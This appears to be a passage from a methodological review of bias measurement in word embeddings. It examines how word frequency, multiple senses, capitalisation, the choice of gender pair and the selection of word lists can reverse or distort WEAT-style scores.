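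This suggests a less favorable explanation of the high alphas. Words with similar meanings have similar vectors, so those remainders should affect them similarly whether or not the theme has a gender lean. Ten of the 23 gender pairs are kinship terms, which may be why the family list did so well. Du and colleagues did not test this explanation, which would require a baseline such as the alphas of lists on themes with no obvious gender association. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025), which applies alpha to embedded questionnaire items, calculates a baseline by averaging alpha over 10,000 sets of random vectors. It cites earlier work in which random embeddings performed better than expected.

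The threshold of 0.7 is also easy to reach with eight words. If their scores are equally variable, an average correlation of 0.23 between words is enough. Alpha is still 0.89 when seven of the words correlate perfectly with each other and the eighth moves in exactly the opposite direction.

Du and colleagues showed that the words on most lists respond in similar ways to a change of gender pair. A list that fails this test, such as maths on r/AskHistorians, gives an average that depends heavily on the pairs chosen. They say they did not study validity, which is whether a score measures what it should. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026), a framework for checking embedding-based measures, treats reliability as a prerequisite for validity. A high alpha meets that prerequisite but does not show which way any word leans.

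### How often do the directions differ?

Counting the positive and negative scores would show whether the words agree, but Du and colleagues do not print the individual scores. The clearest published examples concern occupations. GESIS Methods Hub's *Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT)*, a tutorial for social scientists, gives a list of 76 occupations a single score of −6.34 in the Google News embedding, where negative means male. The tutorial concludes that the concept of occupation is associated with men, but its plot of the individual words shows that "nurse", "midwife" and "housekeeper" lean female.

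*Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (Sutton, Lansdall-Welfare and Cristianini, 2018) ranked 62 occupations by gender association in a GloVe embedding of Wikipedia and newswire text. "Manager", "engineer" and "driver" were among those most associated with men, and "housekeeper", "nurse" and "therapist" among those most associated with women.

Occupations are an easy case, because nobody expects them all to lean one way. There is much less evidence about the eight-word lists. Bolukbasi and colleagues mention that "geometry", from the maths list, has a strong male bias. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak found many outliers among the individual similarities behind published averages, but they studied other lists. None of these works counts the words on the science, arts, maths, career or family lists that lean the opposite way from the rest of their list.

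The count would take a few lines of code. The free software package sweater, which the tutorial also uses, returns a separate score for every word in a WEAT test, according to its documentation (2023). The documentation's example reruns the maths and arts test but reports only the effect size.

### Real differences within a theme

Some words on a list disagree because the things they name differ. The list of 76 occupations includes both "surgeon" and "nurse", and an embedding that gave them the same lean would poorly reflect how people write about them.

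Sutton and colleagues compared their occupation scores with official UK employment figures and found a correlation of 0.57 between a word's male lean and the proportion of men in the job. They then removed a gender direction, the difference between "himself" and "herself", from every vector. The correlation fell to 0.18 and was no longer statistically significant. So part of the disagreement among occupation words reflects the labour market, as Caliskan and colleagues had found with American data. But a correlation of 0.57 accounts for only about a third of the variation in the scores (0.57² = 0.32), and the rest could have other causes.

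In Sutton and colleagues' results, "secretary" was among the occupations most associated with men. They do not comment on this, but it may be because their training text included a large archive of newswire, in which a secretary is often a member of a government.

### Several senses of one word

All the meanings of a spelling share one vector, and therefore one score. This probably affects some words on the standard lists. "Addition", on the maths list, appears mostly in "in addition", and "novel", on the arts lists, is also an adjective. Lower-casing the text can add to the problem by merging "art" with the man's name Art.

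To separate the meanings, Zhou, Kaneko and Bollegala (2022), in *Sense Embeddings are also Biased*, used embeddings that have one vector for each dictionary sense. For comparison they built an ordinary word vector by averaging the vectors of a word's senses. The gender component of that average is the average of the senses' gender components:

$$g\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}v_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}g\cdot v_i$$

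The senses of a single word can cancel each other, just as the words on a list can cancel in a signed mean. If one sense has a gender component of +0.10 and another has −0.10, the word appears neutral.

Zhou and colleagues looked at six occupations that are also verbs: engineer, carpenter, guide, mentor, judge and nurse. In a sense embedding called LMMS, the noun "nurse" leaned strongly female and the other five nouns leaned male. Most of the verbs leaned less strongly. For "black", the LMMS bias score was 4.64 for the racial sense and 1.64 for the colour, where 0 means no bias. The gap was much smaller in a second sense embedding, ARES (5.67 and 4.83), so the effect of separating senses depends on the model.

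They also reran several WEAT tests. With separate senses instead of averaged vectors, the effect size for science against arts rose from 1.38 to 1.66 in LMMS and from 0.92 to 1.44 in ARES. This fits the idea that mixing senses blurs the difference between lists. However, the sense version takes the highest similarity among all combinations of senses, and that rule may have produced some of the increase.

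Retraining the embedding won't reveal that a word's score mixes several senses, because an ambiguous word apparently gets much the same mixture every time. In Du and colleagues' regression, the number of senses a word has in the dictionary database WordNet explained almost none of the variation in test-retest reliability.

### Word frequency

A word's frequency can also affect its direction. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) scored whole vocabularies against eight female and eight male attribute words. In a widely used set of GloVe vectors, roughly the 3,200 most common words leaned male on average, and less common words leaned female. In the Google News vectors, a large shift towards male appeared only among the 100 most common words.

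Valentini and colleagues tested whether common words lean male because they really occur in more male contexts. They shuffled all the words of the English Wikipedia into random order, five separate times, and trained new embeddings on the shuffled text. Shuffling keeps every word's frequency but destroys its contexts, so it removes any genuine association. The average male lean still grew with frequency in both GloVe and SGNS, and rare words still leaned female in GloVe.

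Valentini and colleagues think the scores reflect the unequal frequencies of the attribute words. Their Wikipedia text contains "he" 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million times. Embeddings encode frequency as well as meaning, so a common word can be closer to the more common pronoun. In the same text, "man" occurs 1.9 times as often as "woman", though Ethayarajh and colleagues took the two to be about equally common.

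Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, tested the idea by changing how often a single attribute word appeared. They deleted random sentences containing "he" until its count fell from about 12 million to 1 million, then to 100,000 and to 10,000, while the count of "she" hardly changed. At each step they trained new embeddings and scored 4,384 words against the pair (she, he).

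In GloVe, as "he" became rarer, frequent words (more than 100,000 occurrences) shifted towards female and rare words (fewer than 10,000) shifted towards male. When "he" was rare enough, "war", "battle" and "art" leaned more strongly female than "hostess", and "lioness" leaned more strongly male than "wrestler". "Art" is on both of the standard arts lists. In SGNS, only the frequent words shifted, and in FastText, a related algorithm, every word ended up leaning female.

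These reversals come from an extreme setting. At the last step "she" is about 300 times as common as "he", whereas in the original text "he" is about three times as common as "she". The experiment shows that frequency can reverse a word's direction without any change in how people use the word, but not how many words this affects in ordinary text. Words with scores near zero are most at risk.

Frequency can also mislead someone who compares whole lists. Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, used 1.12 billion tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas. They trained a word2vec model on about 1 million tweets drawn from all the areas, then continued training a copy for each area on 500,000 local tweets. WEAT gave each area a score for how much more closely white names than Black names were associated with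 pleasant words. They compared these scores with five regional measures of racial attitudes and segregation:

| Regional measure | No controls | Standard controls | Control for name frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias (reaction-time test) | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Explicit bias (self-reported) | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Racial resentment | −0.19 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Opposition to affirmative action | −0.23 | −0.18 | −0.08 |
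| Residential segregation | −0.19 | −0.12 | −0.12 |

The figures are standardised regression coefficients, which equal correlations when there are no controls. The standard controls include poverty, education and population density. All the coefficients in the first two columns of figures are statistically significant, but for three of the measures the association is the opposite of what would be expected. For instance, areas with more racial resentment had *lower* anti-Black WEAT scores. Once van Loon and colleagues controlled for the share of name mentions that were distinctively Black names, none of the five associations was significant.

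One proposed explanation is word frequency. People use negative words less often than positive ones, and embeddings tend to group words by frequency, so rare names end up nearer to negative words. Black names are rarer on Twitter in areas where fewer Black people live, so WEAT scores show more anti-Black bias there, regardless of what residents write.

The case is weaker for segregation, where the coefficient is −0.12 with either set of controls and only the significance disappears. The study also doesn't prove that frequency produced the original WEAT result on names, since it examines differences between regions. But frequency affects each name separately, so it alone can cause a list that mixes common and rare names to contain words that point in opposite directions.

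### Training noise

The last cause is chance in training. Du and colleagues' test-retest results suggest that its effect is small for common words. In their regression, the best predictor of a word's having stable bias scores was how stable its vector was across random seeds, and more frequent words had more stable scores.

A word's score can change sign between seeds even when the intraclass correlation is high. The statistic compares the variation between seeds with the variation between gender pairs. Suppose a word's scores vary across gender pairs with a standard deviation of 0.05, and changing the seed shifts them all together with a standard deviation of 0.01. The intraclass correlation is 0.0025 / 0.0026 = 0.96, which counts as excellent. But if the word's mean score is +0.005, a new seed can easily make it negative.

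Retraining with new seeds also uses the same text, where a rare word may appear in only a few contexts. *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* (2024) gives intervals for the error that comes from such limited data.

### Telling the causes apart

Each cause leaves a different trace, so a researcher who finds an opposing word can test for them:

| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to it |
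|---|---|---|
| Training noise | Retrain with new seeds | The direction changes between runs |
| Word frequency | Shuffle the text and retrain | The word leans the same way in shuffled text |
| Several senses | Score each sense separately, or substitute a synonym with one meaning | The direction depends on the sense |
| Real difference | Compare with outside data, such as employment figures | The lean matches the data and persists in other texts |

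Training noise is worth checking first, because the other checks mean little if the direction isn't stable. Someone with only ready-made vectors can't retrain or shuffle, but can still look at a word's nearest neighbours for signs of another sense, or plot the scores against frequency rank.

For frequency there is also a way round the embedding. Valentini and colleagues compared the cosine score with one based on pointwise mutual information (PMI), which counts how often a word *x* appears near the attribute words in A and in B:

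$$\text{Bias}_{\text{PMI}}(x)=\log\frac{P(x\mid A)}{P(x\mid B)}$$

This score showed no clear dependence on word frequency, though it skewed slightly male at every frequency level. But it is noisy for rare words and misses associations between words that seldom occur together. Researchers who prefer the cosine score can choose attribute sets with similar average frequencies, or duplicate documents before training until the frequencies match.

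More than one cause may affect the same word. Suppose "art" leans male by 0.03 in real text and by 0.05 in shuffled text. If the effects of frequency and context simply add up (probably only roughly true), the word's contexts pull it towards female by 0.02, but the effect of frequency hides this.

Whether a longer list would help also depends on why the words disagree. Independent training errors tend to cancel as a list grows, and this is the case defenders of averaging have in mind. The effect of word frequency does not cancel, because adding more rare words to a GloVe list moves its mean further towards female. If "surgeon" and "nurse" really lean in opposite directions, adding more occupations gives a more precise average of two leanings that a reader would want to know separately.

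## Does a word keep its direction when it is capitalised, made plural or scored with another gender pair?

A word can change direction when it is written in a different form. In the Google News embedding, "surgeon" leans male and "surgeons" leans female when Zhang and colleagues score them with the cosine rule and the pair (she, he). A list of occupations could reasonably include either form.

Zhang and colleagues assumed that such choices should make little difference. A plural occurs in different contexts from its singular and has a different vector, but people's stereotypes about surgeons don't depend on how many surgeons there are. Nor should they depend on a capital letter, or on whether (she, he) or (woman, man) stands for gender. The researchers allowed for some noise, expecting scores to be stable only most of the time.

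They took 320 professions and ten gender pairs from Bolukbasi and colleagues, and scored every profession with the cosine rule, RIPA and the neighbourhood measure. Three of the pairs are pronouns, such as (she, he), one is first names, (mary, john), and six are words for people, such as (mother, father) and the more casual (gal, guy). To test word forms, they kept the 230 professions whose plural, capitalised and all-capitals forms are all in the vocabulary.

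### What kappa measures

Zhang and colleagues treated each way of scoring as an annotator who labels every profession male or female, according to the sign of its score. They then measured how well the annotators agree. A raw percentage would be misleading here, because two annotators who each label a random half of the words male will agree on about half of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

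$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *pₒ* is the share of words on which two annotators agree, and *pₑ* is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Suppose that 115 of the 230 professions lean male in the ordinary form and 115 in the capitalised form. Then *pₑ* is 0.5. If 182 professions keep their direction and 48 (21%) change it, *pₒ* is 0.79 and kappa is 0.58.

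The percentage of professions that change direction at a given kappa depends on how evenly the labels are split. If 80% of the professions lean male in each form, chance agreement is 0.68, and a kappa of 0.58 means that 13% change direction. Zhang and colleagues report few of the percentages behind their kappas, so the conversions below assume an even split. The true percentages are lower if most professions lean the same way.

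A kappa from 0.21 to 0.40 is commonly called fair, from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, and from 0.61 to 0.80 substantial.

### Capitals and plurals

The table gives the agreement between a profession's ordinary form and each variant, averaged over the ten gender pairs:

| Variant | Example | Cosine rule | RIPA | Neighbourhood measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First letter capitalised | Professor | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
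| Plural | professors | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| All capitals | PROFESSOR | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.40 |

On an even split, capitalising the first letter reverses the direction of 17% to 23% of the professions, making them plural reverses 22% to 27%, and writing them in all capitals reverses 30% to 36%. If the words on an eight-word list behaved like these professions, capitalising the first letter would reverse one or two of them, and all capitals would reverse two or three.

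Agreement varies widely between gender pairs, and no pair is best for every change, so a researcher can't avoid the problem by picking one dependable pair. Under the cosine rule, agreement between a word and its capitalised form is 0.79 with (daughter, son) but 0.42 with (mary, john). The pair (daughter, son) also has the highest agreement for all capitals, at 0.48, but the lowest of the ten pairs for plurals, at 0.33. For all capitals, agreement with the popular pair (she, he) is only 0.19.

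The neighbourhood measure is the steadiest of the three in every row. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the forms of a word share many of their nearest neighbours.

They also capitalised the gender pairs but not the professions, comparing (she, he) with (She, He), for example. Mean agreement was 0.42 for the cosine rule, 0.43 for RIPA and 0.39 for the neighbourhood measure. Under the cosine rule, agreement was highest for (she, he), at 0.65. It was only 0.03 for (gal, guy), so the capitalised pair predicts the ordinary pair's directions hardly better than chance. This may be because "Gal" and "Guy" are also first names. For (mary, john), agreement was 0.32, and the lower-case version is probably the unusual one, since people seldom write those names without capitals.

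Capitalising the gender pair is a bigger problem than capitalising a target word such as "professor", because it changes every score on the list instead of just one.

### Changing the gender pair

Zhang and colleagues compared all ten pairs at once using Fleiss' kappa, the version of kappa for more than two annotators. It was 0.45 for the cosine rule, 0.42 for RIPA and 0.29 for the neighbourhood measure. Under RIPA, for example, "surgeon" leans male with (she, he) and female with (woman, man).

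Only about a quarter of the professions had the same direction with all ten gender pairs under the cosine rule or RIPA, and fewer than 15% did under the neighbourhood measure. If each direction were decided by a coin toss, all ten would match only 0.2% of the time, so the pairs do have something in common.

The sizes of the scores changed too. To judge how large the changes were, Zhang and colleagues scored 48,088 common words with each of the ten pairs and took the standard deviation of all the scores, which was 0.053 for the cosine rule. Switching gender pairs changed a profession's score by at least one standard deviation 69% of the time under the cosine rule, 66% under RIPA and 71% under the neighbourhood measure.

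These shares are surprisingly high, because two numbers drawn at random from a normal distribution differ by at least one standard deviation only 48% of the time. This may be partly because professions have larger scores than most words, so their scores have more room to change. Bolukbasi and colleagues found a mean magnitude of 0.08 for occupations in this embedding, on a slightly different scale, while a standard deviation of 0.053 implies a mean magnitude of about 0.04 for common words in general.

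Ethayarajh and colleagues argued that RIPA is robust to a change of word pair if the two pairs' difference vectors are roughly the same, and gave (man, woman) and (king, queen) as an example. When Zhang and colleagues swapped those pairs, 91 of the 320 professions (28%) changed direction.

The choice between the cosine rule and RIPA matters much less than the choice of gender pair. With the pair held fixed, the two rules agreed on direction with a mean kappa of 0.83. Each agreed only moderately with the neighbourhood measure (0.48 and 0.49), so switching to that measure reverses about as many professions as changing the pair does.

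### How similar vectors get opposite signs

With a case-sensitive vocabulary, word2vec gives "professor", "Professor" and "PROFESSOR" separate vectors, each trained only on the places where that exact string occurs. "Professor" often comes before a name, and "PROFESSOR" is most likely to appear in headlines. The three vectors are similar only to the extent that the words appear in similar contexts. All-capitals forms probably keep their direction least often because they are rare and their contexts are the least like ordinary prose.

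Two words with very similar vectors can have gender scores with opposite signs. If the gender direction is (1, 0), words with vectors of about (0.05, 0.999) and (−0.05, 0.999) have a cosine similarity of 0.995, but one leans male and the other female because their scores are on opposite sides of zero. Most words score close to zero, and the common words had a mean score of −0.001.

The same thing happens when the word stays put and the gender direction moves. A short calculation gives the number of reversals to expect. Take two gender directions at an angle *θ*, and a word whose vector is equally likely to point any way. Only the part of the word's vector that lies in the plane of the two directions affects the signs, and that part is equally likely to point anywhere around a circle. Each gender direction divides the circle into a male half and a female half. The two dividing lines cross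 at the angle *θ*, and the signs differ only in the two opposite wedges between them. Together the wedges take up 2*θ* of the full 360 degrees, or 2*π* in radians, so for directions with cosine *c*:

$$P(\text{signs differ})=\frac{2\theta}{2\pi}=\frac{\arccos(c)}{\pi}$$

Randomly oriented words split evenly between the two directions, so the corresponding kappa is 1 minus twice this probability.

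| Cosine | Angle | Words that change direction | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 60° | 33% | 0.33 |
| 0.62 | 52° | 29% | 0.43 |
| 0.80 | 37° | 20% | 0.59 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 10% | 0.80 |
| 0.99 | 8° | 5% | 0.91 |

The difference vectors of the ten gender pairs have a mean cosine of 0.5 with one another. Zhang and colleagues rightly describe this as very high for embeddings, since the cosine between random difference vectors averages 0.00, with a standard deviation of 0.09. But two pairs with a cosine of 0.5 still give opposite directions for one randomly oriented word in three. The cosine would have to be 0.95 to reduce that to one in ten.

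Professions keep their direction only slightly better than random words would when the gender pair changes. The observed kappas for professions were 0.45 under the cosine rule and 0.42 under RIPA, against 0.33 for random words. If the words split evenly between the two directions, a typical change of pair reverses 28% or 29% of professions, compared with 33% of random words. As the formula implies, pairs with more similar difference vectors agreed more closely on the professions. Zhang and colleagues found a high correlation for each of the ten pairs.

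Random orientation is a baseline here, not a description of real words. Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019), in *What are the biases in my word embedding?*, used a similar baseline for a significance test. They rotated all the word vectors at random 10,000 times while leaving the vectors of people's names in place, and counted how often an association between names and words was as strong as the real one. Rotation preserves the relations among the words and destroys only their alignment with the names. Similarly, the kappa of 0.33 describes words with no particular alignment with gender. The excess over 0.33 is a rough sign of how much real gender lean the ten pairs measure in common.

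The formula also works for two forms of a word scored with one gender pair. The angle is then between the vectors for the two forms, and the gender direction is the one with random orientation. Zhang and colleagues found a mean cosine similarity of 0.62 across 550 related word pairs, such as (apple, apples). If professions and their plurals are about that similar, the expected kappa is 0.43. The observed kappa was 0.46 under the cosine rule. The match may be partly luck, since many of the 550 pairs did not consist of a singular and its plural.

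### Words whose gender is known

Agreement between two scores doesn't show which of them is right. To test that, Zhang and colleagues used 13 pairs of animal names whose gender is part of their meaning, such as (hen, rooster). Half of the 26 names are female, so chance agreement is exactly 0.5 and every kappa can be converted into a number of correct answers.

The best kappa was 0.54, which corresponds to 20 of the 26 animals classified correctly. Several gender pairs, including (she, he), reached it under the cosine rule. With (female, male), 14 were correct, one more than expected from guessing. Averaged over the pairs, the cosine rule classified about 71% of the animals correctly, RIPA 68% and the neighbourhood measure 58%. With (woman, man), the neighbourhood measure classified "bull" as female.

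Ambiguity can explain some of these errors, since a word like "lion" can mean either a male or any member of the species. But it can't explain the error on "bull", and these words should be easy to score. If a measure gets the direction of "bull" wrong, there is little reason to trust its score for "surgeon".

The neighbourhood measure was the steadiest when a word changed form and the least accurate on animals, possibly for the same reason. It tends to give similar scores to words that share many neighbours, as "professor" and "professors" do and "hen" and "rooster" probably do.

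The other test with known answers used stereotypes. The Bem Sex Role Inventory, published in 1974, lists traits that people considered desirable in men ("assertive") or in women ("compassionate"). Zhang and colleagues added related forms, which gave them 58 words. Mean kappas against the inventory were between 0.17 and 0.19. Kappas were close to zero with (woman, man) and highest with (mother, father), at about 0.45. Word form mattered again, as the neighbourhood measure with (woman, man) scored "compassionate" as male and "compassionately" as female.

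These low figures are weaker evidence against the measures than the animal results are. News articles may not connect such traits with women and men the way the inventory does, so a low kappa could accurately reflect the text.

### How much do the reversals matter?

A change from +0.002 to −0.002 reverses a word's direction but hardly changes its score. Zhang and colleagues count it the same as a change from +0.10 to −0.10, and they don't report how large the reversed scores were. The random baseline gives a rough idea of how often such scores are small. For two gender directions with a cosine of 0.5, a random word's two scores behave much like two normally distributed numbers with a correlation of 0.5. A third of words then get opposite signs, but only 7% do so with both scores more than half a standard deviation (0.027 under the cosine rule) from zero. So in nearly four out of five of these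 random reversals, at least one score is within half a standard deviation of zero.

Weak reversals have little effect on a signed mean, because replacing one score near zero with another barely changes it. They matter more when a researcher counts how many words lean each way or reports that a particular job is "male" in the embedding. Still, 7% of the words, or about one in 14, lean clearly towards one gender with one pair and clearly towards the other with a different pair.

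WEAT has another defence. Zhang and colleagues scored words with one gender pair at a time, whereas the standard gender tests use eight attribute words on each side. Averaging should help. Suppose each pair's difference vector consists of a shared gender part and an unrelated remainder, equal in size, which gives the observed cosine of 0.5 between pairs. In an average of eight pairs the remainders largely cancel, and two separate averages of eight have a cosine of:

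$$\frac{0.5}{0.5+0.5/8}=0.89$$

Reversals among random words then fall from 33% to 15%. The true benefit is probably smaller, because real remainders are somewhat related, since several pairs are kinship terms. Averaging the attribute words also does not bring "professor" and "Professor" closer together, so the results on word form need less downward adjustment when applied to WEAT.

The study covers one English embedding and one kind of word. The GloVe vectors used for the original WEAT results are also case-sensitive, so the same mechanism applies to them, though the number of reversals could differ.

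Other embeddings, such as FastText and its extension Floret, build a word's vector partly from fragments of its spelling. "Professor" and "professors" share most of their fragments, so they should get more similar scores. Turkish NLP Suite (2025) trained Floret on Turkish web pages, academic papers and medical journals to study how word structure affects gender bias, comparing each word with "kadın" (woman) and "erkek" (man). Word structure matters more in Turkish than in English because Turkish nouns have many more forms, with suffixes for number, possession and grammatical case.

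A reversal may also be correct. "Judge" with a capital often precedes the name of a particular judge, and "Baker" and "Carpenter" are surnames. If the judges in the news are mostly men, "Judge" may lean male in the text for reasons that don't apply to "judge". Zhang and colleagues assume that a word's social bias stays much the same across its forms, which is doubtful for titles and surnames.

But this defence of the embedding weakens the case for the word list. A researcher who puts "judge" on a list of occupations means the job, not a particular spelling of the word. If the two spellings really do have different associations, the researcher has to say which one should represent the job, and why.

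### What lower-casing fixes and what it merges

One way to deal with capital letters is to lowercase the text before training. Antoniak and Mimno (2021) did this in *Bad Seeds* with newspaper articles, Wikipedia articles and book reviews. They had gathered 178 word lists from 18 earlier works, and capitalisation differed between the lists.

After lower-casing, "professor", "Professor" and "PROFESSOR" share one vector, so capitalisation can't change the word's direction. The vector is also trained on more examples. The direction can still change when the word is made plural or scored with another gender pair. The three spellings also still have different associations in the text, and the single vector blends them, much as a signed mean blends the scores of the words on a list.

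The blend is worst when a capital letter is all that separates a name from an ordinary word. The lists that Antoniak and Mimno reproduce include "chip", "frank", "amber" and "crystal" among the white names, and "ebony" and "jasmine" among the Black ones. Suppose that "Amber" leans female by 0.10, that "amber" leans male by 0.02, and that the ordinary word is three times as common as the name. If the merged vector is roughly a weighted average, "amber" leans female by only 0.01. (These figures are invented.)

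Racial terms have a similar problem. *The Pile* (2021), which documents a large collection of text for training language models, notes that "black" and "white" often do not refer to race, so it counted the words that occur near phrases such as "black man" instead. Many writers now capitalise "Black" when they mean people, which would help to separate the two meanings, but lower-casing the text removes this distinction.

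Swinger and colleagues used capitals to separate first names from other words. They searched for biases automatically by comparing clusters of capitalised first names with clusters drawn from the 30,000 most frequent lower-case words. They still had to remove names such as "May" and "Virginia", because the month and the state are also capitalised.

There is also a middle course, which Bolukbasi and colleagues took: keep the case-sensitive embedding but use only its lower-case words.

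| Treatment | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Keep case and look words up as written | Separates "Amber" from "amber" | The spelling on the list can decide the direction |
| Keep case but use only lower-case words | Ordinary words have one consistent form | Names and acronyms are missing or depend on rare spellings |
| Lower-case the text before training | All spellings have one vector | Merges names with ordinary words |

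The right form of a word depends on the list. Lower-case words are a sensible choice for occupations, but a test on people's names needs the capitals. Researchers using newer models may not have a choice, because, as *An Empirical Study of Model Casing in Learned Sparse Retrieval* points out, most recent leading language models come only in versions that distinguish capitals.

### Looking words up

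Researchers who download an embedding have to match their word lists to its vocabulary, or words can drop out of a test. WEFE, a software toolkit that runs WEAT and similar tests, looks up each word exactly as written by default. Its guide, *Bias Measurement*, applies the toolkit to 34 European American and 32 African American names, all capitalised, in a GloVe embedding of tweets whose vocabulary is entirely lower-case. Every name is missing, so the test returns no number. When the guide lower-cases the names first, only "wardell" is missing, and the effect size is 1.27.

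A partial loss of words is easier to miss than a test that returns nothing, because the toolkit stops a test only when a list loses more than 20% of its words. In the same embedding, the science list loses two of its eight words, presumably "Einstein" and "NASA". That is 25%, so the science test stops. An arts list that lost only "Shakespeare" would be 12.5% short, so the test would run on the other seven words, and the user would get a warning only if they had asked for one.

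A user can also give WEFE several forms of each word to try, such as the original spelling and then lower case. According to its source code, WEFE normally uses the first form it finds in the vocabulary, but under another setting it uses every form it finds. In a case-sensitive embedding, "Einstein" and "einstein" could then both enter the average, so Einstein would count twice and "physics" once. The extra forms can also hide missing words, because WEFE calculates how many words are missing by comparing the number of vectors it found with the number of words on the list.

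One of the lists in Antoniak and Mimno's appendix, which is supposed to represent Asian people, reads "asian, asian, asian, asia, china, asia". The repeats come from the way the words were originally grouped, although they look like different spellings merged by lower-casing. Manzini and colleagues arranged the words in six sets of three, with one word for each racial group. *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (2021) prints the sets, of which the first is (black, caucasian, asian) and the fifth is (africa, america, china). The list in the appendix consists of the last word of each set, in order.

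Manzini and colleagues' method compares each word with the average of its own group, so "asian" can reasonably appear in three groups, with different other words each time. The repeats are a problem only when someone makes a list from the last word of each of the six groups. "Asian" then makes up half of any average over that list, however it is capitalised.

WEFE supplies these words both as separate lists and in their original groups. Its code stores each vector under the word's spelling, so a repeated word is stored only once. This reduces the six-word list to "asian", "asia" and "china", which the toolkit counts as a loss of 50%. With the default settings, a test on that list gives no numerical result.

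## How much does the result depend on which words are chosen?

The average of a short list can depend heavily on a single word. If a list of *n* words has a signed mean of *m*, removing a word with score *sᵢ* moves the mean by:

$$\frac{m-s_i}{n-1}$$

Suppose seven words score +0.04 and one scores −0.04, so the signed mean is 0.03. Removing the opposing word raises the mean by (0.03 + 0.04)/7 = 0.01, which makes the list look a third more biased. Removing any one of the other seven lowers the mean by 0.0014, so the opposing word has seven times as much influence on it as any other word.

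Removing a word that opposes the signed mean can only strengthen the list's existing lean. To reverse the lean, a researcher has to remove a word on the same side as the mean, and that word's score has to be more than *n* times the mean. This can happen when one strong word outweighs a majority. Take a science list that a researcher expects to lean male, with these invented scores:

+0.03, +0.03, +0.02, +0.02, +0.01, −0.01, −0.02, −0.12

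Five of the eight words lean male, but the signed mean is −0.005, so the list as a whole leans female. Replacing only the last word with one that scores +0.04 raises the mean by 0.16/8 = 0.02, to +0.015, which makes the list lean male.

The effect size can change even more, because the strong word also inflates its denominator, the standard deviation of all the scores. If the comparison list has four words at +0.02 and four at −0.02, the replacement lowers the standard deviation of all 16 scores from 0.036 to 0.021 and raises the effect size from −0.14 to +0.71. If the standard deviation had stayed the same, the effect size would have risen only to +0.42.

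Replacing one word is unlikely to reverse the direction of a list unless its mean is already close to zero. The replacement changes the mean by the difference between the two words' scores divided by *n*, the number of words in the list. To reverse an eight-word list with a mean of 0.04, the new word would have to score more than 0.32 below the old one. In the Google News embedding, common words' scores have a standard deviation of 0.053 under the cosine rule, so two randomly chosen words typically differ by about 0.075. A random replacement would therefore move the mean of eight words by about 0.009.

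### Choosing attribute words to get a wanted result

Replacing an attribute word can do more damage, since it changes the score of every target word. Ethayarajh and colleagues showed how far someone could take this on purpose. They compared pairs of everyday objects, with one word in each target list and one in each attribute set, and looked for attribute words that would give contradictory results:

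| Target words | Attribute words | Test statistic | Effect size | p-value | Outcome for the first target word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| door / curtain | masculine / feminine | 0.021 | 2.0 | 0 | More male |
| door / curtain | girlish / boyish | −0.042 | −2.0 | 0.5 | Inconclusive |
| door / curtain | woman / man | 0.071 | 2.0 | 0 | More female |
| bowtie / corsage | masculine / feminine | 0.017 | 2.0 | 0 | More male |
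| bowtie / corsage | woman / masculine | −0.071 | −2.0 | 0.5 | Inconclusive |
| bowtie / corsage | girly / masculine | 0.054 | 2.0 | 0 | More female |

The last two rows differ by one word. Both use "masculine", but replacing "woman" with "girly" changes the test statistic from −0.071 to +0.054.

The p-values look decisive only because the lists are short. Two target words allow two splits, the real one and its reverse, so the share of splits with a larger statistic is either 0 or 0.5. The "inconclusive" rows come from the order of the attribute words. For "girlish" and "boyish", the statistic of −0.042 means "door" is the more boyish of the two objects. Listing "boyish" first would change the statistic to +0.042, the p-value to 0 and the outcome to "more male".

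Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that a person who contrives the attribute sets can make virtually any word look gendered relative to another, but their examples are a worst case. The standard gender tests have eight attribute words on each side, so replacing one word changes a target word's score by only an eighth of the difference between the old and new cosines. A researcher with longer lists could still try several reasonable versions and report the one that works best, and readers could not tell.

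### Where published lists come from

Researchers rarely rig a test deliberately, so a more practical problem is how much results vary among lists published in good faith. The main study of this, by Antoniak and Mimno, collected 178 lists, which they call "seed sets", from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias. Some served as target words and others as attribute words, and the longest had 1,460 words.

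Seven of the 18 papers extracted words from a body of text, and seven reused lists from earlier bias research. Six borrowed from psychology and other social sciences, in five the researchers picked words by hand, and three used dictionaries or similar resources. Two relied on crowd workers and two on government population data. Several papers combined sources. Reasons for choosing particular words were often missing. In one case Antoniak and Mimno could not find the full list, and in several they could not tell which list belonged to which experiment.

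Some lists contain the association a researcher might want to measure. A crowd-checked list for ugliness includes "fat", "overweight" and "wrinkled". A list for domestic work includes "mom" and "mum", so a test of whether domestic work leans female would be partly circular. The standard list of unpleasant words includes "poverty", "jail" and "cancer". These words may occur more often near mentions of some groups because of those groups' circumstances, whatever the writer's attitude to the groups.

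### Six lists of female words

To test whether the choice of word list changes a conclusion, Antoniak and Mimno imagined a scholar who wants to know whether book reviews portray women more negatively in one genre than in another. They used Goodreads reviews, 197,000 of romances (25 million words) and 136,000 of history and biography (14 million words). For each genre, they drew 20 bootstrap samples by picking reviews at random with replacement, and trained a separate word2vec model on each. Differences among the 20 models show how much a result depends on which reviews happen to be in the collection.

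They then took six published lists of female words and measured each list's cosine similarity to the average vector of the unpleasant words. The six lists gave consistent results in the romance reviews but widely varying results in the history and biography reviews. Depending on the list, the scholar could see no significant difference between the genres or a much larger one. The lists also disagreed in the ready-made Google News embedding, so small training texts are not the only cause.

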